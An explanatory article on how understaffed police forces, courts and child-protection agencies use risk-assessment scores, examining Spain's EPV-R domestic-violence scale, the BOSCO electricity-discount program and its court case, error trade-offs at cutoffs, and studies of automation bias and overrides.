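# The efficiency paradox: risk-assessment tools in understaffed police forces and courts

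## What is the efficiency paradox?

A risk-assessment tool is a questionnaire or statistical model that turns facts about a person or a case into a score for the chance of future harm, reoffending or missing court. Police forces, probation services and courts use such tools partly because they lack the staff to judge every case in depth. The efficiency paradox is that a tool an agency adopts to save staff time may displace the judgement of the staff it should support, or may create extra work that cancels the saving.

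In 2018 a woman reported her ex-husband to the police in the Basque Country, in northern Spain. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) calls her María. The force had too few officers who could evaluate the danger in such cases, so it used a risk-assessment tool. The police asked María a fixed list of questions, including whether she was an immigrant, whether the man was intensely jealous and whether her life was in danger. Her answers produced a low score, which the police included in their report to the court. The judge read the file and thought the risk was high. María's ex-husband had been stalking her and her daughter, walking around their house and buzzing the entryphone, but the questionnaire did not count this behaviour.

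The tool calculated a score from the answers, and a judge made the decision. The judge in this case departed from the score, which researchers call an override. A busier judge, or one less sure of the subject, might have accepted the low score.

### What is inside the tool

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, concludes that most tools now in use rely on traditional actuarial statistics rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, has nine factors. Its developers appear to have estimated the weight of each factor with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and then rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier. COMPAS, a commercial product whose maker publishes little about how it works, also seems to be close to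 a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one tool in use that was built on modern machine learning, and it belonged to the Pennsylvania parole board.

Developers set the weights by taking a large set of past cases with known outcomes and working out how much each fact, such as age or the number of prior arrests, helps to predict the outcome. *Risk Assessment*, The Appeal's explainer on the American tools, points out that the recorded outcome is often a stand-in for the one that matters. Many developers use rearrest within two years, and rearrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on who offends.

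An officer with the list of weights could redo the sum on paper. If officers defer to such a score, secret weights and a lack of training or time are more likely reasons than the difficulty of the mathematics.

### Cutoffs and errors

An officer cannot act on a score until someone has chosen a cutoff, the score at which a case counts as high risk. Every cutoff produces two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a dangerous case labeled low risk, and a false positive is a non-dangerous case labeled high risk. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases labeled high risk, and specificity is the share of non-dangerous cases labeled low risk.

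To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a police force receives 1,000 reports of abuse a year, of which 100 involve real danger, and scores each report from 0 to 20.

| | Cutoff at 10 | Cutoff at 13 | Every case labelled low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases labelled high risk | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| False negatives | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| False positives | 180 | 80 | 0 |
| All cases labelled high risk | 250 | 130 | 0 |
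| Sensitivity | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Specificity | 80% | 91% | 100% |
| Share of all labels that are correct | 79% | 87% | 90% |

Labelling every woman safe, as in the bottom row, gives the best overall accuracy in the table because most cases are not dangerous, yet it misses every case that is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against accuracy as a measure for this reason.

The row for all cases labelled high risk shows how many cases the force would have to follow up. If it has the capacity for 150 a year, a cutoff of 10 gives it 100 too many. Raising the cutoff to 13 solves the workload problem but labels 20 more dangerous cases low risk. No statistical test can determine whether that is acceptable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold a normative matter, but an understaffed force has an obvious temptation to base it on the size of its staff.

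Better tools would reduce the trade-off, but the existing ones are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one defendant who went on to do what the tool is supposed to predict and one who did not, the tool gives the first a higher score about two times in three.

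The labels can also mislead. The American federal courts use a pretrial tool with five risk levels. According to The Appeal, fewer than 20 percent of people at level 5, the highest, face a new criminal charge while on release, but a judge might assume that people at that level are almost certain to break the conditions of their release.

This is why a person still makes the final decision, at least officially. A judge can use facts that are not on the form, such as the stalking in María's case, but can also be tired or put too much weight on a defendant's manner in court. An override may therefore correct the tool's error or add a new one, and counting overrides is not enough to tell which.

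### BOSCO and the origin of the phrase

The phrase comes from a dispute over electricity bills. Ana Valdivia, who also studied María's case, and the lawyer Javier de la Cueva introduced it in Verfassungsblog's *The Paradox of Efficiency* in April 2022. Their example was BOSCO, a program the Spanish government uses to check who qualifies for an electricity discount known as the *bono social*. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program returns one of three results: the applicant meets the requirements, the applicant does not meet them, or the check could not be completed.

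Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public authorities, had built a web app to help people check whether they were eligible for the discount. Thousands used it, and some reported that BOSCO had turned them down although the app suggested they qualified. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* gives the example of a retired widow who applies on the basis of low income. Her income is slightly too high, and BOSCO would discard her application even though her status entitles her to the discount.

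Over half a million applications failed, and AlgorithmWatch blames the software for some of these refusals but does not say how many. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount. It blamed a complicated procedure and a lack of information about refusals as well as the faulty program, so the whole shortfall should not be attributed to BOSCO.

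Valdivia and de la Cueva start by explaining that BOSCO is a set of if-then rules. In their hypothetical example, a household qualifies if it has more than four members and the applicant earns less than €15,000 a year. If a programmer reverses both inequality signs by mistake, small households on higher incomes get the discount, and large poor ones may go without heating in winter. The program would repeat this mistake in every application it processes, which by their account can be millions in a day, whereas a clerk who misreads a rule affects only their own files.

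They then list the steps needed to run an algorithm at all: digitising the procedure, gathering and cleaning data, training, evaluation, installation, and testing in real conditions. Taking into account these steps, the algorithm's errors, and the independent audits those errors make necessary, they conclude that putting an algorithm into practice is the opposite of efficient.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They quote the political scientist Deborah Stone, who defines an efficient choice as the one that brings the most benefit for a given cost, or costs the least for a given benefit. By that definition efficiency is always a comparison, so an expensive program that makes mistakes can still be more efficient than officials who cost more and make more mistakes. Valdivia and de la Cueva give no costs for BOSCO or for checking applications by hand, and no error rate for either.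 Some of the tasks on their list, such as training on data, do not apply to a program made of fixed rules. They also use "efficiency paradox" in two senses, first for systems that end up inefficient and later for governments' faith in algorithms. A note to the post discloses that de la Cueva was Civio's lawyer in the litigation over BOSCO. The post does establish a narrower but useful point, that an agency has not shown a program is efficient if it counts only the hours the program saves.

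### How the BOSCO case ended

Civio was losing its legal case when the post appeared. It had asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018, and in February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but not the code. A Madrid court ruled for the state in December 2021, as did the National Court in April 2024. The judges accepted a report by a government IT official who warned that attackers could use the code to reach tax and social security data. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) lists cryptocurrency mining on the ministry's machines among the feared consequences.

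Spain's Supreme Court reversed all of this on 11 September 2025. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) ordered the government to hand over the code. The state's lawyers had described BOSCO as merely an auxiliary instrument within an ordinary administrative procedure. The judges held that the program makes a decision that evidently affects citizens' rights, and that it gives no reasons when it finds an applicant ineligible. Applicants have no other way to learn the reasons, so errors are hard to detect, and automation multiplies them.

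In *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, published in El Derecho, Susana de la Sierra Morón describes the program's output as a step that conditions the final act, the electricity company's decision whether to apply the discount to the bill. The company formally acts last but has little left to decide.

The Supreme Court did not rule on whether BOSCO applies the law correctly. Civio wants the code to check this, but it was still waiting for it at the end of 2025, according to its *Management Report 2025*. Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was also preparing new requests for other agencies' algorithms and planned to map where agencies fail to comply with the ruling.

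Unlike a risk-assessment tool, BOSCO makes no predictions. The law determines whether a widow qualifies for a discount, so a programmer who finds a faulty rule can fix it. When the police must decide how to act, they cannot yet know whether a man will attack his former wife. Fixing the code will not eliminate false negatives from a risk score, so a police force has to plan for errors for as long as it uses one.

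### Two claims under one name

People who invoke the efficiency paradox may mean either of two things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

One claim is about cost. The hours that the tool saves come back as errors, appeals, audits and repairs. This is mostly what Valdivia and de la Cueva had in mind, and in principle anyone with the figures can check it. Suppose a tool saves *s* hours on each of *n* cases. Suppose it also causes a share *e* of cases to go wrong that staff would have got right, net of the mistakes it prevents, and that each of these takes *r* hours to put right. Building and maintaining the tool takes *F* hours. The net saving is then

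*n*(*s* − *er*) − *F*.

An agency that saves half an hour on each of 10,000 cases gains 5,000 hours. If 5 percent of the cases go wrong and each takes ten hours to sort out, it loses those 5,000 hours, even before maintenance. But if tired or untrained staff make more mistakes than the tool does, *e* is negative and the tool saves more than half an hour per case before maintenance.

To prove the cost claim, a researcher needs staff hours before and after the tool arrived, the hours spent on upkeep and correction, and an error rate for staff working without it. The researcher also has to look outside the agency. The people whom BOSCO wrongly refused paid full price for their electricity, and Civio spent seven years on its case, but a count of the ministry's staff hours would include neither. Some harms can't be converted into hours, such as an injury after a false negative or a job lost during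 detention after a false positive.

The other claim is about substitution, which occurs when the score settles the decision in practice although a person is formally responsible for it. The 2022 post also includes this idea, in a case where Italy's education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools. The teachers complained that the algorithm had in effect replaced the inquiry an official should have made, and in 2018 an administrative court in Lazio agreed.

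A tool could replace an officer's judgement completely without any loss of efficiency if it were cheap and fairly accurate. The objection would then concern rights and responsibility. A tool may also waste time without replacing anyone's judgement, if officers fill in the questionnaire, ignore the score and decide as they always did.

A high rate of agreement between officials and the score does not prove substitution, because a judge who agrees with the tool in nine cases out of ten may be following it, or may have read the same facts and reached the same view. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the comparison needed, which is between the decisions people make with the tool and the decisions they would make without it. Researchers can estimate this difference by giving the score to some judges and withholding it from others, or by looking at similar cases just above and just below a cutoff.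 Cases in which the score is plainly wrong are especially informative, since an official who is still exercising judgement should depart from it there.

The research so far, which is overwhelmingly American, offers little support for the substitution claim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges override these tools at high rates and that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An average over many courts could still hide substitution in the most overstretched ones. To show that a staff shortage makes officials follow the score, a researcher would have to find that they depart from it less often as their caseloads grow. Officials may also follow a score because they trust it, or because they fear blame if they ignore it and turn out to be wrong, and hiring more staff would change neither motive.

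## Why would a staff shortage turn advice into a decision?

A police force can introduce a risk score purely as advice, without changing its officers' formal powers, and still end up with officers who decide almost nothing. A lack of time alone can cause this. In an invented example, two officers have 840 minutes between them to deal with 40 reports of abuse. A full assessment, in which an officer reads the file, talks to the woman and checks earlier reports, takes 45 minutes. The officers complete 18 assessments and never get to the other 22 reports.

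The force then adopts a risk-assessment tool that takes 10 minutes per case, so the officers can score all 40 cases in 400 minutes. Extending a scored case to a full assessment takes another 35 minutes, so they can extend 12 cases in the remaining 440 minutes. This looks like a reasonable trade, since the unit does six fewer full assessments but now scores every case. Then the force reassigns one officer. The remaining officer has 420 minutes and spends 400 of them on scoring, which leaves 20 minutes, too few to extend a single case.

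| Invented example, 40 cases | Full assessment | Score only | No assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two officers, no tool | 18 | 0 | 22 |
| Two officers with the tool | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| One officer, no tool | 9 | 0 | 31 |
| One officer with the tool | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Losing half the staff halves the number of full assessments without the tool but eliminates them with it, because the scoring still takes 400 minutes and all the lost time comes out of the time for judgement. A rise in reports also reduces the number of full assessments. With both officers at work, 60 cases leave time for only six, and 81 cases leave time for none. Even when officers have no time for full assessments, the force's records would still show an assessment for every woman.

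The officers also have to choose which cases to extend, and the obvious choice is those with the highest scores. That may reveal some false positives, but it will miss false negatives. María's case would have remained a low priority because her low score took no account of her ex-husband's stalking.

### From lack of time to routine acceptance

Even an officer with some minutes to spare may not spend them on checking a score. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who receives advice from a machine and can either accept it or work out the answer alone, at some cost in time or mental effort. In simplified form, the person accepts the advice if

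*v*(*p* − *q*) ≤ *λ*,

where *p* is the chance that the person's own answer is right, *q* is the chance that the advice is right, *v* is the value of being right and *λ* is the cost of the effort. Someone can follow this rule while believing that their own judgement is better than the machine's.

Suppose an officer expects to be right in 80 percent of cases after a full assessment, and expects the score to be right in 70 percent. She would have to extend her assessment in ten cases, at 35 minutes each, to get one more right. Those 350 minutes are most of the spare time in the two-officer unit and far more than the lone officer has. A shortage raises *λ* because every extra minute spent on one woman leaves one less for another.

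Overriding a score takes even more effort if an agency requires written reasons for an override but none for acceptance. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) suggest that child-protection agencies could presume an investigation in every high-risk case unless staff override the score and explain why. They expect the extra effort to increase reliance on the tool while keeping people involved. This is sensible if the tool is good and staff have time. But an officer with 20 minutes left in the day may accept a doubtful score because disputing it requires a form that takes ten minutes.

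Fear of blame probably also discourages officers from changing scores, but mainly from lowering them. An officer who lowers a high score and turns out to be wrong can be blamed personally, whereas one who accepted the score can point to the procedure. Raising a low score is much safer for the officer's career, since few people will complain about an unnecessary visit. Officers are more likely to be put off raising a score by the work that follows than by fear of blame.

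Skills fade more slowly. The lone officer in the example no longer does any full assessments, and a new recruit to that unit might never learn how. After a few years, the force could restore the lost post to make full assessments possible again and find that neither officer does them well.

By then the force may also have planned its staffing around the tool. At 10 minutes per case, one officer seems enough for 40 cases. Full assessments in all 40 would take 1,800 minutes, the work of more than four officers. Haim and Vaithianathan cite Michael Lipsky, who studied front-line public officials and observed that agencies tend to use extra capacity to handle more cases at the same quality. If he is right, the time a tool saves will go to additional reports rather than to the 12 extended assessments that made the tool attractive.

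The links that run through blame, skills and staffing plans are mostly reasoning. The evidence on time and effort is more direct.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person overlooks a dangerous case because the tool did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a mistaken flag. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, where people who have seen a tool make a mistake may start to ignore it, even when it is more accurate than they are.

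The lone officer may have neither problem. She may know that a score is doubtful but have no time to do anything about it. Training her to be more sceptical would not help, because she uses the score in place of her own judgment as a result of her workload.

Research also gives some reason to expect officials to distrust risk scores (algorithm aversion) rather than rely on them too much (automation bias). De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias have mostly looked at diagnostic tasks, such as pilots monitoring a cockpit, where a person could in principle find the true answer. Risk assessment is a forecasting task, and researchers have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, including forecasts of whether defendants will return to court. The same paper cites research in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias, so the prospect of blame may sometimes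 make officials more careful with a score. Much probably depends on whether their superiors ask how the case turned out or only whether they followed the procedure.

### What time pressure does in experiments

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from an AI program. In both rounds, half the images had a time limit.

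The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the advice. An expert who first says 40 percent, sees a prediction of 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway, a reliance of 0.5. Experts relied on the program significantly more for the images with a time limit. In about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the program's answer. The time limit did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the program less, which is at least consistent with the worry about fading skills.

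The program also improved the experts' overall performance and reduced the harm the time limit had done to their unaided estimates. A hurried person may rely more on a tool and still do better than a hurried person without one.

Researchers disagree about how generally time pressure increases people's reliance on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence for this effect robust and uses the effect to check a new measure of reliance. Forty people built web applications with AI tools of their choice, half in one hour and half in four. The check assumes that a valid measure should be higher for the one-hour group. Rosbach and colleagues call the earlier findings mixed and cite one experiment in which people relied less on automation when time was critical.

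Extra time does not guarantee independent judgement either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated for longer than those with little at stake, but tended to defer to wrong advice more often. The result is a trend rather than a firm finding, but it gives reason to doubt that a few more minutes per case would solve the problem.

A deadline in an experiment is a poor imitation of a staff shortage. Officers who use the same tool under pressure for years could learn where it fails, or they could stop checking it for errors.

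### Do people try less when the machine improves?

People may defer to a machine even when they are not in a hurry. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans proposed in 2020 that a machine's quality and the effort of the person working with it may be substitutes, so that people put in less effort as the machine improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a model of this and tested it on recruiters.

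In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether a job candidate is good, and a machine's signal implies a probability *P* that the candidate is. The recruiter can go along with the signal and will then be right with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. Alternatively, the recruiter can pay a cost *C*, worth less than half of a correct decision, and find out for certain. The effort is worthwhile only if

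*C* ≤ *P* ≤ 1 − *C*.

When *C* is 0.2, the recruiter looks closely at candidates whose probability lies between 20 and 80 percent and follows the machine on the rest. A more precise machine gives more candidates a probability nearer 0 or 100 percent, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates and misses more of the machine's remaining errors. Their combined accuracy can therefore fall as the machine improves, until the machine is so good that the recruiter's effort no longer matters.

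A staff shortage can be treated as a higher *C* in Dell'Acqua's model, although the model is not about understaffing. If *C* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the recruiter examines only candidates scored between 40 and 60 percent, even though the machine is no better than before. The model also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which does not suit police work, where a missed attack is far worse than a wasted visit. An officer should therefore look into low scores much more readily than the formula implies.

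Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications each, and could check their judgments against the applicants' real test results. Some recruiters had no AI, some had perfect predictions, and others had a program they knew was right about 85 percent or about 75 percent of the time. Recruiters with the 85 percent program followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent program. They were also less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a measure that took into account how confident they were in each decision.

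Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same data. He reads the regression results as showing that recruiters chose correctly in 72.3 percent of cases without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker program and 74.4 percent with the better one. The better program alone would have been right in 85 percent. On these figures, recruiters lowered accuracy by overruling good advice, and Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also notes that the instructions praised the better program more, so the wording may have caused the differences, and he doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same gap in accuracy. He is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

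I think Collins is right about accuracy, so the experiment is decent evidence that people look less closely when they have a better tool, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions.

 His remedy, however, assumes that the person has nothing to add, which was not true of the judge in María's case.

### Why agreement proves little

Spanish police accept about 95 percent of the risk scores from VioGén, the national tool for estimating the danger to women from partners and former partners. That rate alone does not prove that the scores have replaced officers' judgment, because it can occur whether officers' overrides are very good or very bad.

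Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100. Officers at one station override only the ten wrong scores. Officers at another override ten scores at random, which on average means nine right ones and one wrong one. Both stations agree with the tool 90 percent of the time, but the first gets all 100 cases right and the second averages only 82. A station that accepted every score without reading it would get 90 right, so never overriding the tool can be more accurate than overriding it badly.

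The first two stations differ in how they treat wrong scores, but a forecast is seldom clearly wrong at the time. Even if a few men with low scores go on to attack, the scores may have been as good as the information allowed. To compare the stations, researchers need scores that are wrong for an identifiable reason, such as a software fault.

### The glitch in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns a family's administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the tool flagged the case, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. The county later discovered that a glitch had put false zeros into some calculations, so workers had seen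 some scores that were too high and others that were too low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and analysed 11,802 reports. The workers had clearly paid attention to the tool. They investigated 71 percent of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58 percent before the tool was introduced. The share of all cases they investigated stayed at around 45 percent, probably because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow.

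The workers still used their own judgment when scores were wrong. Where the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose true score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. The county offered the family services after more than half of the investigations into underscored cases, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations, so the workers had good reason to be suspicious. They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged cases and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake.

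When Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the episode in 2022, with a somewhat different sample, they again found that workers caught scores that were too low. They also pointed out that the glitch had not affected families at random, so the affected families may have differed from the rest in ways unrelated to the score, which makes it hard to say exactly how much the workers relied on the tool. The finding is still evidence against blind obedience, because workers who simply followed the displayed score would have treated families with equal scores alike.

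The mistaken flags are more troubling because workers seemed more inclined to investigate a case that had one, and these investigations appeared less likely than comparable ones to lead to services or a reopened case. Only 41 cases had a mistaken flag, so this is at most weak evidence of automation bias, but it was found where overrides required a supervisor's approval.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers otherwise did so well because they could still open the original records, including those the glitch had turned into zeros, and had time to read them. Another possible reason is that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Whether people hired afterwards would catch the same errors is an open question. An understaffed agency could still provide access to the records, but it would struggle to give workers time to read them, and access is of little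 use without that time. It would also struggle to retain workers who had learned to make these decisions without the tool.

### A score for mornings only

Haim and Vaithianathan studied small teams in a large county in the western United States that decide how to handle reports of child abuse or neglect. Each team meets for an hour to decide on up to four reports, which leaves about 15 minutes for each. From December 2021 the team leader could consult a risk score, but a technical limitation made it available only in morning sessions, so afternoon teams did the same work without it.

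In the main analysis of 6,845 observations, the tool made teams less likely to investigate low-risk and medium-risk reports and had no clear effect on high-risk ones. The size of the effect is uncertain. Relative to reports in the very lowest category, the tool reduced investigations of low-risk reports by 13 percentage points in a simple model, but by a marginally significant 7 points in the model with the most controls. The effects faded over time, even as staff consulted the tool more often.

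The study's design is weaker than its abstract suggests. Haim and Vaithianathan explain in their discussion of limitations that unreliable timestamps made it impossible to compare morning and afternoon sessions before and after the tool arrived, although the abstract describes that comparison, with about 130,000 observations. The sessions also differed in other respects. After the tool arrived, morning teams chose to investigate 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. This raw difference is in the opposite direction from the reported effect.

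The study can show at most that the score influenced decisions, because it provides no way to determine whether teams were right to depart from it. Even so, it is some evidence against the idea that lack of time is enough to cause substitution. The teams had 15 minutes per case and a score in front of them, but they did not simply follow it. Haim and Vaithianathan think that group discussion protects the teams from automation bias. An understaffed police station is unlikely to have a group of up to four people free to discuss one report.

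### What carries over to police and courts

The Allegheny result shows that trained officials can recognise a wrong score in real cases with serious consequences. There is no obvious reason why police officers or judges should lack this ability, but they may lack the information they need to use it. The hotline workers could check the score against the caller's account, which the tool did not use. A police officer who fills in a questionnaire gets the score and most of a first impression from the same answers. If the form has no question about stalking and there is no time for further conversation, the officer has nothing to check the score against.

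Judges are better placed in this respect, because a hearing gives them facts and arguments from outside the tool. American judges often override scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the research that they use the scores as a shortcut. But a hearing of a few minutes may add little, and a judge who relies on a police report also misses whatever the questionnaire left out.

Neither child-protection study compared well-staffed periods with understaffed ones. The closest either came to studying a shortage was Allegheny County's approval rule, which made some overrides harder to make than others. The evidence on that rule comes from 41 cases.

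## What happened when Basque police used a score to make up for missing specialists?

Since 2007, the Ertzaintza, the Basque police force, has used a 20-item scale to score men reported for violence against a partner or former partner. The scale, known by its Spanish abbreviation EPV, is meant to predict the risk of severe violence against a partner. The force now uses a revised version, the EPV-R, which produced the low score in María's case. Critics describe it as a substitute for specialists the force did not have.

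### Was there a shortage?

Valdivia and colleagues attribute the scale's introduction to this shortage, but they give no staffing figures and cite no police document. Echeburúa, Amor and colleagues (2010), the psychologists who developed the scale, give a different reason in *Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave contra la pareja*. They say it should help people without clinical training, such as police officers and judges, choose protection measures when a woman first files a complaint. They also wanted a scale suited to Europe, because most existing ones came from North America, where the use of weapons is different.

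The best evidence from outside this dispute is a test review by the Spanish psychologists' association (COP). *Evaluación de la escala EVP-R* explains that the officer who took the complaint used to judge the danger subjectively and set the protection measures on that basis. This is fair evidence that officers were doing a specialist's job without a specialist's methods, but we have only the critics' word that the force was short of staff.

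Any saving from the scale comes mainly from not needing a psychologist in the room, so it would do little for a force that was short only of time. Its developers estimate that it takes 30 to 45 minutes to apply in most cases. In 2022, 4,507 women in the Basque Country reported their partners. Applying the scale once for each of them would take between 2,250 and 3,400 hours, or the working year of one or two officers.

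### From 58 questions to 20

The developers began with 1,081 men whom women had reported to the Basque police between October 2005 and August 2006. *Assessing risk markers in intimate partner femicide and severe violence* (Echeburúa, Fernández-Montalvo and colleagues, 2009) classed 269 of these cases as severe and 812 as less severe. A case was severe if the man had killed or tried to kill his partner, used a weapon or dangerous object, or caused injuries.

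The interview had 58 items, which the developers took from their clinical experience, earlier research and suggestions from commanders in the force's gender violence unit. They kept the 20 that best separated the two groups. These cover the couple's origins, the state of the relationship, the violence, the man's behaviour and history, and the woman's vulnerability. In the original version, every "yes" is worth one point. A total of 0 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 9 moderate, and 10 or more high.

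The 2009 paper calls this structured professional judgement. Calvo Marugay (2020) explains in *Límites de las herramientas de valoración de riesgo en contextos policiales* that the term usually describes a method in which a specialist works through a list of risk factors and then decides how high the risk is. With an actuarial tool, a formula determines the risk level. The EPV is much closer to an actuarial tool, since the officer adds up the points and reads the risk level off the total. That is presumably why officers without a psychologist's training could use it.

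### The table at a cutoff of 10

The developers tested the scale on the same 1,081 men, with 10 as the cutoff for high risk.

| | Score of 10 or more | Score below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe violence | 129 | 140 | 269 |
| Less severe violence | 151 | 661 | 812 |
| Total | 280 | 801 | 1,081 |

Calvo Marugay reprints these counts from the 2009 paper, and the 2010 paper has the same percentages. Valdivia and colleagues also use these counts, but they slightly misstate the rule. They write that a score of exactly 10 is non-severe, whereas the developers treat it as high risk.

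The three usual measures follow directly from the table:

- Sensitivity: 129 ÷ 269 = 48.0%
- Specificity: 661 ÷ 812 = 81.4%
- Accuracy: (129 + 661) ÷ 1,081 = 73.1%

An officer who ignored the questionnaire and called every case less severe would have been right 812 times, or 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 790 times for the scale. The scores still help distinguish severe cases. Of the men who scored 10 or more, 46 percent belonged to the severe group, compared with about 17 percent of those who scored lower. The scale's overall ability to rank cases, at 0.69, is in the same range as that of the American pretrial tools.

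COP considers a sensitivity of 48 percent too low, given what an error can mean for the woman, and that seems right. But the critics misread the 140 missed cases in two ways.

Some of the 140 misclassified high-risk cases, and perhaps most of them, were rated moderate risk (a score between 5 and 9). Valdivia and colleagues say that about half of the high-risk cases were misclassified as low risk, but the published table does not separate the low and moderate bands.

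The critics also say that the men in the missed cases could go on to murder their partners. The table doesn't show what any of these men did next. They were in the severe group because of what they had already done when the police interviewed them, so the 48 percent measures how well the questions sort men by their past violence.

This does not strengthen the case for the scale, because the test was easy. Some of the questions, such as those about threats with weapons and violence likely to cause injury, overlap with the definition of a severe case. The developers also tested the scale on the same men they had used to choose its 20 items, which usually makes a tool look better than it will on new cases.

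A proper test would follow men after the police score them. According to COP, the developers acknowledge they have not done one, and point out that it would be difficult because the police protect the women. If a man with a high score does not attack, the score may have been a false positive or the protection may have worked.

### Does the revised scale do better?

In the 2010 revision, Echeburúa and colleagues kept all 20 items but gave them different weights. Eleven are worth 3 points each, six are worth 2 and three are worth 1, for a maximum of 48, and high risk starts at 24. The weights come from 450 questionnaires completed in 2008 and reflect how closely each answer correlated with the rest of the questionnaire. They don't measure how well an answer predicts violence, or even how well it separates severe cases from less severe ones.

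Two of the items had practically no relationship with the rest. One covered whether the man or the woman was of foreign origin, and its correlation with the other answers was 0.000. The other covered a recent separation. The developers kept both items, worth one point each, because they thought the 20 items made psychological sense as a set.

COP found no study of the revised scale's sensitivity and concluded that the effect of the new weights was unknown. It also called for a better justification of the new cutoff. Torres Barbero and Ávalos (2025) have since reported much better figures from Argentina in *Argentine Validation of the Predicting Scale for Risk of Serious Intimate Partner*, with a sensitivity of 84.8 percent and a specificity of 81.1 percent. But they used a cutoff of 22 out of 45 and studied 203 women at a public assistance centre, who may differ considerably from the women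 who go to the Basque police.

The Ertzaintza also uses its own risk bands. Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector, says in AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* that a score above 18 means high risk and one above 24 means severe risk. The developers would call a score of 20 moderate. The lower threshold should catch more of the dangerous men but also produce more false positives, though nobody has published figures for either.

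The 48 percent figure therefore applies to a version of the scale that the Basque police no longer use. Critics who quote it as the current tool's error rate claim more than the evidence supports, but the police can't offer a better figure.

### How a police aid became court evidence

An officer interviews the woman and the man, fills in the scale and gets a risk level. The police then decide how to protect the woman until a judge rules on the case. Calvo Marugay lists escorts, discreet surveillance and permanent contact with the victim among the possible measures.

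There is some evidence that the scale replaces officers' judgement at this stage. COP reports that police stations that made the scale part of their procedure now "basically" apply the protection measures laid down for the resulting risk level. The reviewers count this among the scale's strengths because they regard it as more objective than what officers did before. They may be right, but they cite no comparison between the scale and officers' unaided judgement.

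Fernandez told AlgorithmWatch that officers may raise the tool's risk level but never lower it, and that they normally do raise it. If "normally" means in most cases, the score determines the final risk level much less often than the psychologists' review implies. The force does not record these changes, so there is no way to tell. The rule is sensible for a tool that misses dangerous cases, but an officer who recognises a false positive cannot correct it.

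In every case, the police include the result in the report they send to the court. Spanish law requires the judge to consider how dangerous the man is when deciding whether to forbid him to approach or contact the woman. Julián García Marcos, a Basque judge who wrote the critique with Valdivia and Hyde-Vaamonde, says the woman's injuries and testimony sometimes make the answer clear. In less clear cases, the judge may have to decide within an hour.

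The EPV-R's designers listed judges among its intended users and encouraged its use beyond the police. Spain's Ministerio de Justicia records that in March 2011 Echeburúa informally authorised the scale's systematic use in a protocol for forensic assessments. Valdivia and colleagues argue that the designers did not fully anticipate its use in court, but this evidence makes that doubtful. A better criticism is that judges received the score without instructions. García Marcos tried repeatedly to find out what the score was based on and failed.

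### What a judge cannot see in the score

A judge cannot tell from the risk level in a police report how much of it depends on the officer's opinion. One item, worth 3 points, is "very intense" jealousy or controlling behaviour, but the scale does not define "very intense". In the development sample, officers saw such behaviour in 76.6 percent of the severe cases and 55.9 percent of the others. Fernandez thinks that jealousy is sometimes so obvious that it doesn't take a psychologist to spot it. He also explained that the item on foreign origin applies only to people from non-Western cultures, so a French man would not count. Officers apparently have no list of countries and decide for themselves.

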